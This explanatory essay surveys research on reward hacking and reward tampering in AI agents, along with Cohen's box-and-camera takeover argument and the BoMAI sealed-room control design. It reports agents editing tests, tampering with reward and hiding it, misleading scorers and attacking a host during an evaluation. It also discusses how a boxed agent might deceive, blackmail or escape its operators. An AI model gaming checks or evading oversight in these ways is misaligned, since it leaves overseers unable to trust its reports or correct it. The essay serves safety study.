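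A finding of tampering also doesn't imply that the agent was trying to raise its score. By design, the labels don't depend on intent or on whether the change helped the new version. An update that loses part of a log can count as tampering, just like one that fakes a result.

Wang and colleagues call for tamper-proof evaluation channels. Their figures suggest that locking the evaluation code alone could prevent up to 59 percent of the findings in HyperAgents and 38 percent of those in AFlow, but the rest lay outside that code. An agent with locked tests could still affect which results the system records and which version it selects.

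### From 45 trials to the present

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) had earlier tested whether language models trained in easily exploited environments would take the more drastic step of changing the reward itself when given greater opportunities. The models tampered with their reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 percent, and tried to hide it in seven, according to *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026). Training on milder forms of exploitation could thus lead to reward tampering, in conditions that the researchers had built to encourage it.

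The 0.14 percent figure is not comparable with the 54 percent from ImpossibleBench, because changing a reward function and passing an impossible test are different acts, and the agents had different training, tools and opportunities. Later work adds evidence from models that nobody had trained specifically for such an experiment. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2025 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which o3 tried to mislead the scoring program by replacing the function that reads the time. Ozer and colleagues also describe chess experiments in which some models altered the game's environment when ordinary play seemed unlikely to win. In another line of research they review, models that learned to exploit the rewards for coding tasks also attempted sabotage in 12 percent of cases in a test involving safety research.

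The most serious case involved deployed systems outside their test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR judged in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### How far the constructed tasks generalise

ImpossibleBench gives agents an unusually strong reason to cheat, because its tasks cannot be passed honestly. Under the same conditions, the models passed an average of 83 percent of the original SWE-bench tasks, so cheating could have improved the result on only the other 17 percent. The cheating rates on impossible tasks therefore cannot be used to estimate how often agents cheat on normal work.

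NIST, the US standards agency, reported a much lower figure for ordinary tasks. It examined 498 SWE-bench tasks for solutions that a model had found by looking up a newer version of the same code. It identified two, both by o3, and none by the other models it examined. This count covers only one way of copying an answer and excludes interference with tests. Zhong and colleagues read some of the transcripts that their monitors had flagged on unaltered tasks, and found cheating in most of them, in the form of modified tests or special-casing.

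Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more often on the impossible version of a task when the original version was easy. They suggest that an agent has to understand a large program before it can find a way to cheat.

It is harder to establish why models cheat on these tests than how often they do. A model in one of these evaluations gets feedback about its tests, but it is not trained on that feedback and receives no reward in the technical sense. Zhong and colleagues interpret the behaviour as a form of reward hacking in which the model treats passing as its goal. The model might equally be following a habit from training, or giving more weight to the failing test than to the instruction to stop. There is a separate dispute about whether trained agents pursue reward at all. A forum post, *cs2881r week 8 when agents prefer hacking to failure*, reports that agents facing impossible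 tasks often acknowledged that they were acting dishonestly. These statements make an innocent misunderstanding less likely, but they do not show what caused the behaviour.

Claude Sonnet 3.7's edit was cheating only in a broad sense. The researchers had made the test wrong, and the model reversed the faulty check. This broke a clear instruction, but it made the test a better measure of the specification, which is the opposite of sensory tampering. To deal with the same ambiguity, *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts every edit to a test file as reward hacking and separately checks the submitted solutions, some of which were correct.

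### A weak test and a corrupted one

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) catalogues shortcuts in software tasks and distinguishes *test-oracle tampering* from *visible-test overfitting*. An agent tampers with the test oracle when it changes whatever is used to judge correctness, such as the tests or their expected outputs. It overfits to visible tests when it writes code to suit the particular tests it can see.

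Suppose a function should double any number, and the only test checks that f(2) = 4. An agent can pass by changing the test to accept anything or by writing a function that always returns 4. If it changes the test, a pass no longer carries any information about the function. If it writes the always-4 function, the test still works and correctly reports that f(2) = 4, but the designer has mistakenly treated that result as proof that the function doubles every number. The always-4 function is like cut glass in front of a working camera.

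Making the test file read-only is a good defence against an agent that alters the test, but it doesn't stop the agent from passing a test of f(2) with a function that always returns 4. Adding a test for f(3) would expose that function, but an agent that can read the new test can add another special case. A hidden test with a random input is harder to anticipate, because the easiest way to pass for every number is to double it. This only works if someone can work out the correct answer for the new input. That is easy for doubling, but a large software project may have no source of correct answers beyond its existing tests.

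## Sealing the room: closing the route through the outside world

A coding agent with locked tests can still cheat through the program it writes, just as a robot with a sealed camera can cheat through the scene in front of the lens. To close these routes, a designer would have to ensure that the agent gains nothing by rearranging its surroundings. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would otherwise take control of whatever delivers its reward. Cohen and Hutter had already helped design a possible remedy, which puts the agent in a sealed room with the person who rewards it.

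### The box and the camera

The argument starts from a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The box is always right, which sets aside the problem of measuring what people value. A camera films the box, a program reads the digits in the picture, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent must learn from experience how its actions affect this number.

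Two hypotheses about the reward fit everything the agent has seen so far. The reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera reads. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen calls the box hypothesis "distal" and the camera hypothesis "proximal", because the camera is closer to the agent's computation.

| Situation | Number on the box | Number the camera reads | Reward if the box hypothesis is true | Reward if the camera hypothesis is true | Actual reward |
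|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary day | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A better day | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The agent holds a paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary days both hypotheses predict the same reward, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged. An agent that starts out thinking the box hypothesis ten times as likely will still think so after a million ordinary days. When the agent uses the piece of paper, it gets a reward of 1, which refutes the box hypothesis. From then on it tries to maximise what the camera reads.

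No experiment could rule out the camera hypothesis in favour of the box, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera. Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent that learns its goal from observations can never separate the message from what it is about. A better reward formula would not help, since the box is already right. Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that a more careful designer could have avoided the problem.

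### Six assumptions

In the interview, Cohen goes through the assumptions behind the argument one at a time:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test when the answer is worth more than the test costs.
3. It doesn't start out thinking the box hypothesis vastly more plausible than the camera hypothesis.
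4. Testing the two hypotheses costs it little.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it enough power to secure its reward for good.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

Assumptions 1 to 4 lead the agent to run the test. Assumptions 5 and 6 turn the result into a danger to people.

The test is worth running if p·g·m > c, where p is the agent's prior probability for the camera hypothesis, g is the extra reward per step that it could get by controlling what the camera sees, m is its planning horizon (the number of later steps it cares about), and c is the reward it gives up to run the test. In the following examples, g is 0.4.

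| Probability of the camera hypothesis, p | Cost of the test, c | The test pays if the agent cares about more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.6 | 150 steps |
| 1 in 100 | 60 | 15,000 steps |
| 1 in a billion | 0.6 | 1.5 billion steps |

Cohen thinks assumption 3 fails for a chess program. "I get reward for winning at chess" is a much simpler hypothesis than "I am on Earth, where a computer simulates a chess game, and someone could interfere with that computer", so a rational chess program would spend no time on the second. But an agent that must understand computers and cameras for its work already has most of what it needs to represent the camera hypothesis, so that hypothesis adds only slight complexity.

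One interviewer suggested teaching the agent that paper in front of the lens doesn't count. Cohen imagines a button that people press to mark such rewards as invalid. The agent could then switch to the hypothesis that its reward is whatever the camera reads while nobody presses the button. This hypothesis is a little more complicated than the original, and Cohen wonders whether designers could add enough such complications to make an agent dismiss it.

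The step from tampering to catastrophe is the most speculative. In an article that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter reason that an agent can always use more energy to reduce the risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person will damage its camera, so it would end up competing with people for all the usable energy on Earth. Cohen adds that small-scale tampering is a poor plan for an agent that cares about the distant future, because people might switch it off. The conclusion holds only if the agent values even tiny increases in the probability of lasting reward and nothing in its objective discourages it from using so much energy.

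Guarding the agent with other AI systems might not help. If the guards also pursue reward, the agent could offer to secure their reward along with its own, and Cohen sees no reason for them to refuse.

### What a tamper-proof camera changes

If the designer seals the camera, the cable and the program that reads the digits, the agent can still hold a piece of paper in front of the lens. A barrier that keeps paper away from the lens would prevent this simple test, but it would give the agent no evidence for the box hypothesis, because both hypotheses would still predict every reward the agent receives.

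The barrier does affect assumptions 4 and 5, because it makes the agent give up more reward to run the test and rules out some ways of controlling the reward. In the calculation above, increasing the reward lost to the test from 0.6 to 60 raises the necessary horizon from 150 steps to 15,000. An agent with a shorter horizon will leave the camera alone. An agent with a longer one has a reason to get past the barrier, but until it finds a way, it can raise the camera's number only by raising the number on the box, so it behaves well.

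When the interviewer suggested tamper-proof wires and a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, Cohen replied that he already assumes tampering is very hard. In his scenario, the agent has to take over the world to tamper. Stronger protection therefore doesn't answer his argument unless it holds against an agent with that much power.

### A room with one door

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) takes another approach: making power over the outside world useless to the agent. Its design is BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), where "myopic" means that the agent cares only about rewards in the near future.

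BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts by printing text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. This repeats for a fixed number of steps, called an *episode*, and BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the reward for the current episode only. To leave, the operator presses a button that ends the episode before the door opens, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for each remaining step.

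| Element | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Operator inside the room | Conversation with someone who could act on the outside world at once | Influence on the operator |
| Sealed walls | Effects on the outside world during the episode | Leaks that the builders didn't foresee |
| Reward counted within one episode | Any gain from what happens later | Any gain available before the episode ends |
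| Door that ends the episode | The chance to collect more reward after the operator leaves | A reason to keep the operator in the room |

In the usual boxed-AI setup, the computer has no connection to the outside world, but people outside can talk to it. The AI could persuade one of them to carry out its plans while it keeps collecting reward. BoMAI could also persuade its operator to do something after leaving the room, but by then the rewards for that episode are final.

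In a causal diagram of the sealed room, in the style of Everitt and colleagues, no chain of arrows runs from BoMAI's action through the outside world to a reward in the same episode, because the operator carries influence into and out of the room only between episodes.

Cohen expects a well-built room to make assumption 5 false, because no sequence of actions would let the agent take over the world before its rewards ended. The short horizon also weakens assumption 4, since a test takes up a larger share of the period over which the agent maximises reward. BoMAI can still learn with a short horizon, because it can use its experience from every earlier episode while ignoring the rewards of later ones.

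### Making the agent believe in the room

The diagram describes the real room, but BoMAI acts on a learned model of the world, so a version of the box-and-camera problem appears here too. The agent could believe that its reward is the number the operator enters or the number stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever altered the memory, both hypotheses fit the data. Under the memory hypothesis, BoMAI might have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the stored rewards. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram does not guarantee safe behaviour.

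BoMAI's prior biases it against models of this kind from the start. Each candidate model is a computer program that predicts observations and rewards. A program can use unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ cells during an episode, and its prior probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, for example, 20 extra cells make a program about a million times less likely. A program that predicts only the room can pause its simulation of the outside world until the episode ends. One that makes the current reward depend on outside events has to keep track of those events during the episode, which should take more memory.

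The safety theorem concerns *benign* models. A model is benign if what it predicts as reward doesn't depend on outside events that the current episode's actions cause. The theorem states that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. It rests on these assumptions:

- BoMAI's candidate models include a true model of the world.
- Every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory during an episode than the true model.
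- Nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the algorithm.

With enough experience, BoMAI's preferred model becomes as accurate as required. If β is small enough, BoMAI will probably also stop preferring models that use more memory than the true one. By the second assumption, any accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than that, so the preferred model must be benign.

The argument depends mostly on the memory assumption, and the evidence for that assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning and found that they used more memory in larger environments. This supports the idea that a bigger system takes more memory to model, but none of those environments contained anything like a room with an outside world. A harsh penalty on memory use may also slow learning, because it favours a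 cruder model over the true one when the cruder model needs less memory.

The theorem covers BoMAI's eventual behaviour but gives no guarantee for its first episodes. Informally, Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn early on that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. A human mentor could demonstrate this in the first few episodes.

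The mentor, who is a different person from the operator, also takes over whenever BoMAI needs to explore. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) make the probability of handing over an episode proportional to the information BoMAI expects to gain from it, up to a maximum of 1. BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty, so it can learn only a finite amount, and the mentor's episodes become rare. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. This proof also requires that BoMAI's candidate models of the mentor include the true one.

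Nobody can run BoMAI, because it has to consider models that simulate the entire world to be sure of including the true one. Its designers hope that features of the room will carry over to practical systems, though each would need its own analysis.

### What the room leaves open

BoMAI earns reward by convincing the operator, and a wrong answer can be as convincing as a right one. The episode rule makes some questions particularly unsafe to ask. Suppose an operator with chest pains asks whether he needs a doctor. If BoMAI says yes, he will leave and it will receive zero reward for the remaining steps, so it has a reason to say no.

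Cohen and colleagues consider deception tolerable here because people can notice it and try again. If a proposal turns out to be faulty, a better-informed team can go in, ask for a new proposal, and use the next episode to ask for the best argument against it. Cohen says in the interview that designers can tinker with a system as long as its failures are not catastrophic.

This depends on how much harm a bad answer can do outside the room. BoMAI aims neither to cause harm there nor to prevent it. A convincing design for a new drug could have dangerous side effects, and the operator might not find out until people had taken it. The operator could also leave the room with false but attractive beliefs and spread them. The theorem rules out a motive for such outcomes but does not cover how often they would happen by accident.

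BoMAI's designers worry more about blackmail. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gave it a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. The designers argue that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing once he leaves. This works if he knows which of his actions would carry out the threat. They add that a threat of global catastrophe is probably not the most believable threat it could make.

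The walls are another weak point, because the room is designed to block every known way for information to travel, and an advanced agent might discover a way that its builders did not know about. Cohen suggests monitoring the room for possible leaks and ending the episode at the first sign of one, which makes safety depend on another set of sensors. The clock also needs protection. An agent that cares only about the next hour could gain by breaking the signal that marks the end of the hour, if it could do so in time. Cohen therefore says that designers choosing a safe episode length should consider how long it would take to break the clock, as well as how long it would take to seize power.

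The room also limits what the agent can do. BoMAI can propose a cancer treatment but can't run the trial, and its work is useful only to the extent that the operator understands it. For simple tasks, an automatic scoring program could replace the operator. A robot that fetches diamonds, drives a car or runs a factory could not work in a sealed room unless the room contained its whole workplace.

Cohen has also worked on an agent that plans pessimistically, so it doesn't need a room to limit what its plans can achieve. It considers many plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the model that predicts the lowest reward for it. If the set of models is large enough, at least one will predict a bad result for any radically new action, so the agent avoids such actions.

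### Whether trained agents pursue reward

The argument about the box assumes an agent that tries to maximise reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes that training by reinforcement learning normally produces one. He has policy-gradient methods in mind. In the simplest version, the training program adjusts the network's weights after each attempt by

α·R·∇log π(a | s),

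where π(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to action a in situation s, ∇ marks the change in weights that would raise this probability fastest, R is the reward that followed, and α is a small constant. The reward determines how strongly the training program reinforces the action. Nothing in the formula requires the network to represent reward or to care about it. A robot that earned reward for fetching diamonds may simply become a robot that fetches diamonds.

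Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, for example, a reward optimizer would choose the reward over the pizza. This definition depends on what the agent chooses, so an agent could meet it without explicitly representing reward.

The interviewer raised a similar objection with Cohen, using an analogy to dog breeding. A breeder who keeps the best performer from each litter may get dogs that do the trick well without any dog ever learning that selection took place. Cohen replied that some tasks require an agent to work out its goal as it goes along. An agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games has to watch the score to find out what each game rewards. It must therefore treat some observation as evidence about its goal, and it may be able to interfere with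 that observation. A chatbot that treats "perfect, that's great" as a sign of success could try to influence what its microphone picks up.

Part of the disagreement is about words. If someone says a chess program just wants to win, Cohen would say it is convinced that reward comes from winning, which is the case where assumption 3 fails. In Cohen's terms, Turner would be claiming that training usually produces agents with a very strong bias towards the task. Cohen doubts this for advanced agents, because he finds it hard to believe that an agent could get far more reward than any person could without trying to get reward. But as long as reward closely follows the task, an agent can get a great deal of reward by trying to do the task. Its behaviour would show whether it was pursuing reward or the task only when the two required different actions.

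Human evolution seems to support Turner, because natural selection favours people who leave many descendants, yet few people make that their goal. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and acts only on lives that people have lived. It has had little time to adapt people to sperm banks, for instance. A reinforcement learner with a model of the world can practise on situations that have never occurred, so its training can correct a habit that would lose reward in them.

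In a note added in September 2023, Turner limited his argument to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the world, so it doesn't cover agents such as AIXI and BoMAI, which use such a model to plan for reward. The forum thread *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports a broader objection from the writer gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The thread's author was still looking for proofs or experiments that would establish how wide that range is.

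Results from 2025 and 2026 don't fully support either position. ImpossibleBench came close to Turner's test because its models had to choose between a false pass and an honest failure. GPT-5 often chose the false pass, but on some tasks its choice depended so heavily on the wording of the instructions that it hardly showed a reliable preference. The test also gave the models no actual reward. In the 2025 self-grading experiment, models were rewarded for inflating their grades, but training would have reinforced this behaviour whether or not they came to value reward.

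A clearer test would train an agent behind a lock that never failed, then remove the lock and see whether the agent tampered before it had been rewarded for doing so. If Turner is right, the agent would have no habit of tampering and might not tamper even with the lock gone. If Cohen is right, a capable agent with a long enough horizon would tamper once it worked out that it could do so safely.
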